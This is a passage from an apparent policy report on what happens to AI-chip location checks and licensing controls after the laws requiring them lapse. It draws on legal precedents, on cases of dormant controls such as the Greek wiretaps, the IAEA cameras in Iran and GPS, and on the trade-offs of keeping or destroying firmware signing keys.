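Operators had to decide which reading to follow. In Sweden, Tele2 told the regulator the day after the judgment that it would stop retaining data on 14 April and erase the data it had already stored. The police complained that they were no longer receiving data. A government-appointed reviewer concluded that the Swedish law was still valid, and the regulator ordered Tele2 to resume retention by 25 July. Tele2 challenged the order in court.

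The British government maintained that its retention rules were still in force, but their legal basis was doubtful because ministers had made them to carry out the directive. Parliament passed a replacement, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, within a week, and it became law on 17 July, 100 days after the judgment. In Austria, however, the duty to retain data ended after the Constitutional Court annulled the national retention law that June.

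The Swedish and British disputes returned to the EU court, which ruled in December 2016 that EU law bars countries from requiring general and indiscriminate retention of such data. By then Britain had passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to replace its temporary law. The ruling came more than two and a half years after the 2014 judgment and largely confirmed Tele2's first reading of it.

A treaty on AI chips could end in a similar way. Members would probably pass national laws requiring their data centres to accept the controls, and those laws would not end automatically with the treaty. A company in a former member state might still have to follow the treaty's rules because its parliament had not repealed the national law.

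### Other laws that could support a control on chips

The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga offered includes a clause under which nothing in the Act may be read to limit any other enforcement authority of Commerce or another federal department, under the 2018 export law "or any other provision of law". The clause creates no new power, and the other powers would remain if it were repealed because they never depended on it. It matters because it shows that the drafters saw the tracking requirement as an addition to existing powers and didn't try to confine tracking to the new Act.

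The 2018 export law is the most likely successor. Where an export needs a licence, Commerce can attach conditions to the licence, and one could require the buyer to answer location checks. Commerce could therefore rebuild much of a repealed tracking scheme one licence at a time. This would be harder for chips that had left the United States without a licence, because there would be no licence to attach the condition to.

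The president could also issue an emergency order under IEEPA, which covers transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A Malaysian company's processors fit that description. But the order has to apply to people or property under American jurisdiction, so the president would probably direct it at Nvidia, which runs the location servers, rather than at the data centre.

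Such an order would have a weaker legal basis than the export orders of 1994 and 2001. Congress had let the 1979 Act run out while intending to renew it, and Rogers relied heavily on Congress's acceptance of what presidents did in the meantime. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would end only if Congress voted to repeal it. In 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who used IEEPA to restore a tracking scheme that Congress had just abolished would come close to that situation.

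The table compares these powers with two narrower ones. The entries are inferences from the laws' wording, because no court has ruled on a lapsed chip control.

| Power after the chip law ends | Could it support location checks? | Could it support licences that chips need to run? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on export licences under the 2018 law | Yes, for licensed exports | Possibly | Does not cover chips exported without a licence |
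| Emergency order under IEEPA | Probably, through the manufacturer | Possibly | Needs a declared emergency; weak after a deliberate repeal |
| Court order in a criminal investigation | Yes, for particular chips | Not as a general scheme | Needs evidence connected with a suspected crime |
| Punishment of violations from before the end | Only through evidence of past locations | No | Gives no power to demand new checks |

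The last row follows from the general savings statute, which covers repealed laws as well as expired ones. If a company hid a diversion in 2029 and Congress repealed the tracking rules in 2030, Commerce could still seek a penalty in 2031. Its investigators would want the old location records, so the department would have a reason to keep them.

Moving to another law could also remove protections. The Chip Security Act's statement that it doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch applies only to that Act. A manufacturer could not rely on the statement if Commerce used licence conditions under the 2018 law instead, and the statement would no longer exist if the Act were repealed. The export lapses weakened the government's position by reducing penalties and police powers, but with chips the change of law might leave the owner worse off.

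### Succession or evasion

The export case suggests that such a move isn't necessarily a trick, because the government was using a power that the legislature had given it for a situation lawmakers had foreseen. The committee described this use of IEEPA openly in 1977, years in advance. Presidents published their orders, the emergency needed regular renewal, and judges refused to let an order do what only a statute could.

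The strongest objection is that the emergency lasted too long. An emergency power is supposed to deal with something unusual, but by 2018 the supposed emergency was that Congress had not renewed one statute since 2001. The committee had wanted a temporary law so that legislators would have to review it, and the emergency orders kept the controls in place without that review. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024) notes that how presidents have come to use the law has led some people to question its oversight provisions.

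A move to another law looks more like evasion when the legislature or a court has deliberately ended the control, when officials keep the new legal basis secret, or when they choose a law because it has fewer safeguards. Suppose Congress repeals chip tracking after a leak of data-centre locations, and Commerce immediately writes the same checks into every export licence. The licences might be lawful, but Commerce would be restoring what Congress had just rejected. If the tracking law had expired during a budget dispute, the same licence conditions would look like ordinary administration.

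Defenders of continuity have a serious argument that even a short gap matters. Without an emergency order, a five-day lapse in export law would have let companies ship controlled goods without the usual licence, and renewing the law afterwards would not have brought those goods back. Continuity also helps honest exporters, who need to know which rules will apply when a shipment reaches the port.

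This argument is much stronger for export licences than for location checks. A chip that nobody checks for five days still has its key, and the manufacturer's server can check its location on the sixth. A smuggler could move the chip during the gap, but the next check might reveal the move. Only a chip that a smuggler moved and disconnected, or moved and returned within the five days, would escape notice. A short lapse in tracking does less damage than a short lapse in export control, so the case for an emergency order to prevent it is weaker.

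When chips need licences to run, continued legal authority may matter most to the chips' owners. An emergency order that kept the licensing office open for six months could keep the chips working while the manufacturer prepared firmware without the licence check. The order would be hard to defend if the office used that time to add new restrictions.

### What a statute would have to say

A sentence saying that the Act expires on a certain date ends the duty under that Act. It doesn't end duties that officials have imposed under other laws, and it doesn't stop anyone from using the control on another legal basis. To end both the duty and the use, a legislature would need provisions along these lines:

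1. On the end date, every regulation, order and licence condition that requires the control ends too, whichever law officials used to impose it. Otherwise the regulations could survive their statute, as the export regulations did.
2. After that date, no official may require, request or use the control under any other law, including the 2018 export law and IEEPA, unless Congress passes a new statute that names it. The word "request" is there to cover informal pressure. Legislators could make an exception for a judge's order about particular chips in a criminal case.
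3. Approvals already in effect end within a fixed period, such as ninety days. An exception for investigations already open needs a final date as well, or it could last as long as the longest investigation.
4. Officials may still punish earlier violations, using evidence they already have, but may not run new checks to find more. They must delete the location records when the last of those cases closes.
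5. The key holders must sign and distribute a release that removes the control, and this duty continues until they have done so.

The fifth provision needs its own savings clause. If the duty to remove the control is part of a temporary statute, it could expire with the rest of the statute before anyone has carried it out. The legislature would also have to keep an official in place with the power and money to enforce it.

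A later legislature could repeal the prohibition by an ordinary vote. But until then, officials could no longer assume they may use the control because no law forbids it, and a president who used emergency powers to restart it would contradict a statute that does. The provisions also leave the manufacturer free to use the control under its own contracts. If legislators want Nvidia to stop checking locations too, they have to extend the prohibition to companies and decide whether customers may still request the service, perhaps to find stolen processors.

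## Whether dormant controls have been used again

A legislature deciding whether to remove a dormant control would want to know how often people use such controls again. Higgs's ratchet and the ease of a second use are reasons to expect reuse, but few cases are on record. Four are well documented. Intruders in Greece used a wiretapping function that the phone company had no normal way to operate. Monitoring cameras in Iran went on recording after inspectors lost access to the recordings. Police in Singapore could obtain data that people had provided for contact tracing. The United States switched off a deliberate error in its GPS signals and left it off.

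Only the Iranian case begins with the end of legal authority over working equipment, as would happen if a chip law were repealed. The other three cases are useful mainly for showing how people came to use a control, or why they didn't.

### A wiretapping function in Greek phone switches

In early 2003 Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company, upgraded the software on its switches, the computers that connect calls. The upgrade, from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, included a function for tapping phones. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs what happened next from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

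Normally, the police bring a warrant to the phone company, and an employee enters the request in a management program. The switch then copies the conversation to a line the police can listen to. The program keeps a list of requests and the switch keeps a list of active taps, so an auditor can compare the two. A tap without a matching request suggests that someone has misused the system.

Vodafone's switches could copy calls, but the company had not bought the management program, so its staff lacked the usual means of ordering a tap or checking for unauthorized ones. The interception function was therefore dormant, although it had never been in lawful use at Vodafone and no law had lapsed. The Greek decree that set out procedures for lawful interception took effect only in March 2005.

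By then, unknown people had been using the function for seven months. In June 2004 they began registering mobile phones to receive copies of other people's calls, and by early August they had registered fourteen. Between 4 and 10 August, just before the Athens Olympics opened on the 13th, they installed their own software in three switches. The software operated the wiretapping function directly, without the management program, and hid itself from Vodafone's technicians. In October they added a fourth switch.

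The intruders tapped about 100 phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military staff, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so it isn't known how many calls they listened to.

The intrusion was discovered because the intruders updated their software on 24 January 2005 and the new version interfered with text messages from another phone company. The switch reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate what looked like an ordinary fault. Ericsson's engineers examined stored copies of the switch's memory and found first the list of tapped numbers and then the hidden software, the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code. They warned Vodafone on 4 March, and Vodafone's chief executive ordered the software removed four days later.

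Prevelakis and Spinellis think deactivating the software almost certainly alerted the intruders before investigators could locate the receiving phones. But their timeline shows no calls from those phones after 4 March, three days before Vodafone isolated the software, so something may have alerted the intruders sooner. Vodafone also lost much of the remaining evidence when an upgrade erased access logs that July and the company destroyed visitor records under its normal retention policy.

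On 9 March Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone Greece's head of network planning, died in an apparent suicide. His family's lawyer disputed that it was suicide, and Prevelakis and Spinellis found no established connection between his death and the wiretaps. The public learned of the affair only in February 2006, and that December the Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. As of July 2007 the police had arrested nobody, according to The Register (2007), and speculation centred on foreign intelligence agencies.

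Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper Chip, commented on the case in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007). According to Spinellis's summary, Blaze's view was that built-in interception functions attract abuse. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, made the same point in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) but put more emphasis on logs and procedures.

The case shows that a dormant function can save an intruder work. Without Ericsson's function, the intruders would also have had to write the code that duplicated and diverted the calls, and more new code would have meant more chances of a revealing mistake. The case doesn't show how much work the function saved, or whether removing it would have stopped them. They were able to write 6,500 lines of concealed code for an obscure type of switch, so they might have managed without it.

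### Cameras in Iran that kept recording

In January 2016, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, began monitoring Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear agreement. Its equipment included cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After the United States left the agreement and reimposed sanctions, Iran gradually stopped complying.

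The break in access came in February 2021. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) quotes a letter in which Iran announced that it would end its voluntary transparency measures on the 23rd, as a new Iranian law required. On the 21st, Iran and the IAEA agreed that limited monitoring could continue for up to three months. The cameras would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. Otherwise they would be "deleted forever", according to Iran's atomic energy organisation, as quoted by The Iran Primer, a reference site on Iranian affairs.

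The IAEA could now have a working camera at a site and still learn nothing from it. The Jerusalem Post reported that in 2022 the agency had cameras at a new workshop in Esfahan but could not confirm whether production there had begun, because it couldn't see the recordings.

Iran had power over the IAEA because it held the camera recordings, which the IAEA could not recreate. Iran could promise to hand them over, withhold them or threaten to erase them. The arrangement also suited the IAEA, which hoped to recover the whole record if the agreement was restored.

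The two sides extended the arrangement by one month, to 24 June 2021. The IAEA's update of 25 June records that Iran had not answered a letter about what would happen next. Iran then said it had taken "no decision" to erase the recordings, according to the Oman Observer's *Iran says 'no decision' taken to erase N-site tapes*. The equipment stayed in use, and Iran let inspectors service it every three months. But in April 2022 an Iranian envoy repeated that the IAEA would get no data until the 2015 agreement was fully restored, according to Press TV's *Iran envoy* (2022).

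The IAEA's seals on the stored data could not guarantee that all of it would survive. In June 2021 an apparent act of sabotage damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, and Iran took down the cameras. When inspectors examined them in September, one camera's data storage unit was missing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Gambrell (2021) reported in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site* that Iran claimed, without evidence, that the attackers had used the cameras to plan the sabotage. The IAEA denied this but let Iranian security officials inspect its equipment before it installed replacements that December. The agency could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing while the cameras were gone.

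In June 2022, after the IAEA's governing board censured Iran, Iran had monitoring equipment removed. Over three days, inspectors took down 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment and one that measured heavy water flow, and stored everything at the sites under IAEA seals. About 40 other cameras were not included because they came under Iran's separate safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

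The IAEA warned in its report of 9 June 2022 that the existing recordings might still be enough to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. Suppose inspectors know that a country had 1,000 centrifuge parts in January, and cameras show that its workshops made 50 a month until June. If nobody watches in July and August, the recordings remain accurate but can't establish how many parts exist in September. Iran could therefore make the old recordings much less useful without erasing any of them. By September 2022 more than twelve weeks had passed, and the IAEA said in its next quarterly report that it expected considerable difficulties even if Iran handed over complete recordings.

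Monitoring partly resumed in May 2023, about eleven months after the removal, when the IAEA installed cameras at workshops in Esfahan (IAEA 2023). This renewed use had a new authorization, a joint statement of March 2023, but it didn't restore the earlier monitoring. In its September 2025 report, the IAEA still lists February 2021 as the last time it could verify centrifuge manufacturing, and it considers the lost knowledge of centrifuge production and stocks impossible to recover.

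Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. The Bushehr power plant is the only nuclear facility that Iran has recently let inspectors visit, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

The Iran case is encouraging for a treaty on AI chips in one respect, because former partners agreed to put some monitoring equipment back. But it also suggests that exchanging signed reports again might not be enough to restart a suspended agreement. If a chip resumed location checks after a year's gap, the checks would show where it was that day, but not what it had computed during the year. If the agreement limited the size of training runs, a state could have finished a prohibited run during the gap and kept the resulting AI model. A chip might keep its own record through the gap,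 but the state that owned the data centre would hold that record, as Iran held the recordings.

### Contact-tracing data in Singapore

Singapore introduced the TraceTogether app during the Covid-19 pandemic to find people who had been near someone infected. The government had assured people that it would use the data only for contact tracing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore's contact-tracing app can be used by police*.

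On 4 January 2021 a member of Singapore's parliament asked whether the police could use data from the TraceTogether app. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) answered that the Criminal Procedure Code already let the police obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether data. The police didn't need a new statute or any change to the app.

The next day, ministers promised to restrict this use to serious offences. Three days after that, in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government admitted that it had been wrong not to tell people that the code applied. It brought an urgent bill to parliament on 1 February. The resulting law, summarised in Smart Nation Singapore's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, limited the use of personal contact-tracing data to its original purpose,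 except in investigations and prosecutions for seven categories of serious offence. That September, the Ministry of Home Affairs told another member that the police had not accessed any contact-tracing data for investigations from February to August.

This system was in daily use and still needed for its original purpose, and no legal authority had lapsed, so it was not a dormant control. But the case shows how a general law can open an existing system to a new use, much as an ordinary court order could make Nvidia locate one customer's chips. It also shows that a legislature can react quickly once it knows about such a use, though parliament learned of the police power because one member asked about it, and the law that followed narrowed the power without abolishing it.

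### The GPS error that stayed off

Selective Availability was a deliberate error that the US government added to public GPS signals to make civilian receivers less accurate than military ones. President Clinton had it switched off in May 2000, and the government said it had no intention of ever using it again. The government could still have turned it back on, because the satellites kept the capability.

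The US government had an obvious reason to restore Selective Availability, the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again when it went to war in Afghanistan and Iraq. *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability* reproduces a notice of 17 September 2001 confirming that the policy of leaving it off had not changed. Another notice, from March 2003, suggests that officials didn't need the error because they could prevent hostile use of GPS in a war zone without degrading civilian use elsewhere. Turning it back on would have reduced accuracy for civilians worldwide, including US citizens, and broken a public promise.

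In terms of the cost inequality, turning the error back on would have taken few resources, but it offered little extra benefit and would have done serious political damage. This explanation relies on the government's public statements, and officials may have had other reasons.

In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) says this would remove a source of uncertainty that had concerned civilian users worldwide. The promise and seven years without the error had evidently not reassured them. Chip owners might also worry about a dormant control, even if nobody ever used it.

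### Why the cases don't give a rate

Three of these four cases involve renewed or unexpected use, but this doesn't mean that three-quarters of dormant controls are used again. Journalists and researchers write about a wiretapped prime minister but rarely about a function that has sat unused in a switch for twenty years. GPS is an exception because millions of people depended on it and the government made repeated announcements.

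Secret use also goes unrecorded, an error in the other direction that makes reuse look rarer than it is. If the Greek intruders had tested their update better, they might never have been caught. On 11 February 2005, before Ericsson had issued its warning, Vodafone installed a routine upgrade on one of the affected switches that happened to destroy the hidden software there. If similar upgrades had reached all four switches before the text messages failed, the taps would have ended and might never have been discovered.

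Published cases are weak evidence of how often dormant controls are used again, as an invented example shows. Suppose people revive 10 of 1,000 dormant controls, and half of those revivals become public. Somebody also writes about one control that stayed unused, so the record contains five revivals and one unused control. Now suppose people revive 200 of the 1,000 but hide this so well that only one revival in forty becomes public. If somebody again writes about one unused control, the record is the same, even though the true revival rate is 20 percent instead of 1 percent.

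To solve this problem, a researcher would need to list a group of dormant controls without knowing what had happened to them, and then examine each one, instead of collecting more famous cases. The group could be every phone switch with an interception function but no management program. *Keys under doormats* cites National Security Agency tests that were closer to this method, because the agency tested the interception-capable switches submitted to it instead of starting from known break-ins. But the agency was looking for weaknesses, and finding a weakness doesn't show that anyone has exploited it.

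The cases offer some evidence about how dormant controls come to be used again. The Greek case shows that a function can be unsafe even if its owner has no way to operate it. Governments don't always reuse a power in an emergency, even when doing so would be easy, as the GPS case shows.

### How AI chips compare

Three features probably affect whether people use a control again: how many parties have to cooperate, whether anyone would notice, and how much it costs. The table compares the cases with two kinds of chip control, assuming that the manufacturer holds the keys and that the chips still contain the function.

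| Control | Who could use it | Who would notice | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek wiretapping function | Anyone with access to a switch and rare programming skills | Almost nobody | Expert work to write and hide new software |
| IAEA cameras in Iran | The IAEA, with Iran's consent | Both sides | A new agreement and physical installation |
| TraceTogether data | Singapore's police, under a general law | Few people unless officials disclosed it | A legal request |
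| GPS error | The US government alone | Civilian users worldwide | A change of setting |
| Location checks on AI chips | The manufacturer, or someone with its keys | Owners who inspect their network traffic | Running servers, perhaps a firmware update |
| Licences that AI chips need to run | The manufacturer, or someone with its keys | The owner of the affected chips | Refusing to sign the next licence |

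Control over AI chips would be about as concentrated as control over GPS. This would make a promise easier to give and to enforce, because one company or agency could be held responsible. But one decision, or one stolen key, could also affect every chip of a given type. If several states had to sign each command, as in some flexHEG designs, the control would be more like the cameras in Iran, which neither side could put back without the other's agreement.

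Location checks are hard to notice, as the Greek wiretaps were, and would be easy to resume, as the GPS error would have been. Of the controls proposed for AI chips, they therefore seem the most likely to come back without public debate, although four cases are too few to establish this. Digital signatures would make an intrusion like the Greek one harder, but they wouldn't stop a manufacturer from resuming the checks itself.

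Refusing licences is easier to notice, but it may not provoke the public anger that a return of the GPS error would have. That error affected every civilian user, while a licence can apply to a single chip. When the US government gave up the general error, it kept the ability to deny GPS selectively in a war zone. An official could stop one company's chips without inconveniencing anyone else, and the company might prefer to negotiate privately to avoid alarming its customers. Vodafone, though a victim of the intrusion, reported it to the prime minister's office rather than the privacy authority, and the public heard nothing for almost eleven months.

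The Greek case also suggests that repealing a chip law could end oversight of the tracking system before the system itself is removed. The manufacturer would have little reason to keep paying for the staff and records that show who has used the system and why. If it stopped paying for them but left the tracking function in the chips, the chips would be much like Vodafone's switches, which could tap calls but had no list of lawful requests to check the taps against. The manufacturer would need to keep monitoring for use until it removed the function, even though every use it found would be unauthorized.

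The data already collected needs the same attention. Fleet Intelligence records are on Nvidia's servers, so after a repeal Nvidia would decide whether to keep them, subject to its contracts and any court orders. If a treaty let each state store its own verification records, a state that left could offer them to the others in return for concessions, as Iran did. Members could reduce this risk by exchanging records regularly while the treaty was in force, so a state that left could withhold only the last few weeks of records. But each state would then have to give its rivals information about its data centres that it could not take back.

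## Whether a switched-off control is safe to leave in the chip

A manufacturer that leaves a dormant control in its chips must decide how long to keep repairing it. A control that can stop a chip has power over almost everything the chip does, so an intruder who finds a flaw in the control may gain the same power. The Greek wiretappers used a function that the phone company had no normal way to operate. But repairing the control requires a signing key, which someone could also use to switch the control back on.

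### Why a repair needs a live key

Suppose the law behind a licence check ends in 2030. The manufacturer signs an update that changes one setting from "on" to "off", and the chips stop asking for licences. The dilemma then develops in five steps:

1. The code for the licence check is still in the firmware, along with the code that reads the setting. In 2031 a researcher finds a flaw that would let an outsider turn the check back on and stop the chips.
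2. The repair is a new firmware version, which the chips will install only if it has a valid signature.
3. Somebody therefore has to keep the signing key in working order for as long as people use the chips.
4. That key can sign any firmware, including a version that turns the licence check on again. Whoever can send repairs has residual update power.
5. If the manufacturer destroys the key, it can no longer reactivate the check. It also can't repair the flaw from 2031 or any that researchers find later.

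Destroying the key also prevents repairs to the rest of the firmware, such as the code that manages memory and networking. Suppose researchers find two serious flaws a year in a chip's firmware, a tenth of them are in the control, and owners will use the chips for four more years. If the manufacturer destroys the key at once, about eight flaws will go unrepaired. If it removes the control's code first and then destroys the key, about seven will. If it removes the code and keeps the key, it can repair them all, but a key that works on the owners' chips will exist for those four years.

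Removing the control is therefore worthwhile, but an owner would still have to decide what to do with the key. That means weighing seven unrepaired flaws against the chance that somebody misuses or steals the key in four years, and nobody has good figures for either.

A flaw that lets a chip's owner evade a restriction hardly matters once the law behind the restriction ends. While the law is in force, though, relying on owners to fix such flaws voluntarily is a serious weakness. Aarne and Petrie remark that without forced updates, "you cannot force users to patch security flaws in the original firmware", and give the example of firmware that fails to block something it was supposed to block. An owner who wants to run a forbidden computation would want to keep that flaw.

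Owners also have their own reasons to fix a flaw that lets strangers stop their chips. The case for forcing updates is therefore much weaker after the law lapses, though a careless owner could still endanger others, for example by letting thieves copy a dangerous AI model. A government that wanted to keep the control in reserve would have more reason to force updates, because owners who had kept an old flaw could ignore the control when it came back.

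### Keys that devices trusted after they had expired

Many devices ignore the expiry date on a signing key. This date is normally included in the key's certificate, the file that links a public key to its owner. If devices enforced it, the manufacturer could sign repairs for three years, for example, and then lose that power without anyone having to destroy anything.

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and began publishing what it had stolen. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and proprietary information. The published files included two certificates for signing Windows software and their secret keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them because Microsoft had exempted older certificates to keep old hardware working. Within days, researchers found malicious programs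 that carried Nvidia's signature. Administrators could set a Windows policy to control which drivers loaded. The stolen keys signed Windows software, not the firmware inside Nvidia's processors, so the theft didn't give anyone control of the chips.

A problem called PKfail affected Secure Boot, the PC version of the signature check that AI chips make when they start. The US National Security Agency's guide *UEFI Secure Boot* explains that each PC has one platform key, which authorizes changes to other keys. Those keys authorize changes to the lists of software that the PC will accept or refuse. Anyone with the secret half of the platform key can therefore change what the PC trusts.

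American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies start-up firmware to many computer makers, gave them a test platform key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The makers were supposed to replace it with their own, but many didn't. *PKfail*, a report on the problem from the security company Binarly's 2024 investigation, says that someone had published the secret half of one test key on a public website. Its list of affected products had almost 900 entries. Binarly found 22 different untrusted keys in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024.

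Binarly then let the public upload firmware for checking. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 firmware images, or about 7.8 percent. The paper's figure of 8.5 percent comes from dividing by the number of images that passed rather than the total. The affected images came from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines as well as laptops and servers.

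According to the expiry dates Pagani lists, 617 of the 777 images in the list relied on a key that had already expired. The published AMI key expired in November 2021 but was still in 230 images. Another key expired in 2012, yet Pagani found it in firmware for devices on sale in 2024.

Manufacturers could repair most of this because they could still sign updates. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, directs owners to new firmware from their suppliers and to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test keys. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that by May 2025 Binarly had found no affected device among those released that year. Binarly dates the first public documentation of the problem to 2016, so progress had been slow.

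Keys that a manufacturer fixes in the hardware are harder to replace. Matrosov and Pagani describe this problem with Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a PC's start-up firmware against a fingerprint permanently written into the hardware. In 2023 criminals stole four secret Boot Guard keys from the computer maker MSI, affecting 116 of its devices. Manufacturers can't easily change the fingerprint, so Binarly still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware from 2025.

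An AI chip that permanently stores its manufacturer's public key could have the same weakness. If a thief has already copied the secret key, destroying the manufacturer's copy makes things worse, because the thief can still sign firmware but the manufacturer can no longer send repairs or, where the design allows it, an update that makes the chips trust a different key.

### What happened when Microsoft's certificates expired

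The largest test of expiry so far came in 2026, when three Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft had issued in 2011 expired. Microsoft gave the dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), PCs without the 2023 replacement certificates still start normally and install ordinary Windows updates, but they can't receive new protections for the start-up process. These protections include additions to the list of software that the PC should refuse, so a PC without them may keep trusting a start-up program after researchers have found it dangerous.

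Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (2026) reports that the June dates passed without widespread failures and that Microsoft had not published how many PCs still lacked the new certificates. The damage may appear only gradually. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) warns that newer operating systems and hardware may eventually fail to load on such PCs.

The PCs kept starting because their firmware doesn't check the dates. *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June*, a post by the Linux company CIQ, explains that the firmware has no reliable way to verify the time when a computer starts. After a user complained about expired test certificates in 2018, Peter Jones wrote on the bug tracker of Red Hat, another Linux company, that nothing in Secure Boot could safely use the dates the way secure websites do. Software that Microsoft signed before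 the deadline also remains valid on any device that still trusts the old certificate, according to *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* (Pratishtha, 2025).

When the old keys expired, Microsoft stopped signing new software with them, but older PCs still accepted their signatures. If someone else had a copy of a key, those PCs would presumably accept software signed with it too. The end of a chip law would have much the same effect as the keys' expiry.

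Sources disagree about whether owners who missed the deadline can still install the new certificates. Eclypsium's *Microsoft Secure Boot certificates expire 2026* describes a "permanent gap" that only new firmware from the manufacturer or a manual recovery can close. Eclypsium sells a product for finding affected machines, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) says that a PC with expired certificates can still install the new ones if it can start Windows and receive updates.

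Microsoft's account fits better with firmware that doesn't check dates. The files that add the new certificates probably carry signatures from before the deadline, and those signatures still work. A chip manufacturer could make use of this after the law lapses. If it signed a final firmware version before destroying its key, owners who were slow to act could still install that version years later.

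Engineers could instead build a chip that enforces the date, but this would end the manufacturer's power and the repairs on the same day, with the same effect as destroying the key on a schedule. Microsoft faces a milder version of this problem with a separate set of certificates, the ones behind Windows Update itself. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that Microsoft has urged users to prepare for a change in those certificates.

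### Who pays for the repairs

While a law requires the control, the manufacturer has to maintain it to sell its chips. After the law ends, the manufacturer will probably keep repairing the firmware of recent models, because its customers expect that. But it will have much less reason to look for flaws in a function that nobody uses, or to support chips it stopped selling years ago.

Microsoft and Dell have stopped supporting some older products. Microsoft provides the new Secure Boot certificates only to supported versions of Windows. The Home and Pro editions of Windows 11 version 24H2 lost support on 13 October 2026, according to Centrum.cz, six days before the last of the old certificates expired. Eclypsium reports that Dell had updated the firmware of its 14th- to 16th-generation PowerEdge servers by the end of 2025 but would not update the 12th and 13th generations, which may still work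 well.

Owners could pay for longer support. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* notes that Windows 10 machines covered by extended support plans for companies also receive the new certificates. A large cloud company could probably buy similar support from a chip manufacturer. A university with forty old chips might not be able to, and only the manufacturer can sign repairs for them.

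There is a good case that the government that required the control should pay to maintain its firmware, since the owners never asked for it. But a manufacturer that depends on this money may find it harder to refuse a request to use the control again. A legislature could avoid this by making manufacturers set aside money for maintenance when they sell the chips. The price of each chip would then include a few years of repairs after the law ends, and no official would have to approve the payments.

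### A setting that switched off part of Intel's Management Engine

Most PCs with Intel processors contain a Management Engine, a small separate computer with its own firmware. It helps the PC start and, on many business models, lets an IT department manage the PC remotely. Some owners distrust the Management Engine because it has extensive access to the machine and they can't inspect or remove all of its code.

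In August 2017 Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, described an undocumented setting that turned off most of Intel's Management Engine. Intel told them that computer makers had asked for the setting for customers who were evaluating the High Assurance Platform, a US government programme for secure computers run by the National Security Agency. Intel also said it had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it.

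With the setting turned on, the Management Engine still ran its early code, which prepares the hardware and starts the main processor, before stopping. The PC would not start without that code. In November 2017 Intel released fixes for several flaws in the Management Engine's firmware. One of the flaws, which Ermolov and Goryachy had found, was in the early code, so a PC with the setting turned on still needed the fix.

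How well a similar setting would work on an AI chip depends on when the control runs. A location check can wait until the chip is operating, so a setting could stop the chip from loading the check's code. A licence check is harder to switch off this way because it may have to run while the chip starts, as it does in Petrie's minimal design for offline licensing. A manufacturer that claims to have switched off a licence check should therefore say which parts of the check's code still run.

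The Intel case also suggests that powerful customers may get a way to disable a control when other customers don't. Buyers connected with a government programme got the setting through their computer makers, while ordinary owners learned of it from two researchers. After a chip law ended, a large cloud company might negotiate for private firmware without the control. Smaller owners would need the law to require the manufacturer to release that firmware to everyone.

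### Four options when the law ends

The manufacturer, or whoever else holds the key, has four main options: leave the control idle and keep repairing it, sign new firmware that lacks the function, hand the key to another custodian, or destroy the key. The table assumes that there is one signing key and that approval doesn't require several signatures.

| Option | Remaining power over the chip | Remaining security risk | Who must be trusted |
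|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the control idle and patched | The key holder can turn the control on with a small update | New flaws in the control and other firmware until repaired; theft of the key | The key holder, to keep making repairs and not to use the control |
| Install signed firmware without the function | The key holder can put the function back, with more work | Flaws in the remaining firmware until repaired; theft of the key | The key holder, to remove the whole function and not restore it |
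| Transfer the key to another custodian | The custodian has the same power, as does anyone who kept a copy | Late or faulty repairs; theft of the key during or after the transfer | The old holder, to keep no copy, and the new one, to maintain the chips and not misuse the key |
| Destroy the key | None, if no copies exist | Every existing flaw stays, and nobody can replace a stolen key | The former holder, to have destroyed every copy |

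Leaving the control idle makes sense if the legislature is likely to renew the law within weeks, or if it has openly decided to keep the control in reserve. Otherwise the chips' owners bear the risk of flaws in a function that doesn't benefit them.

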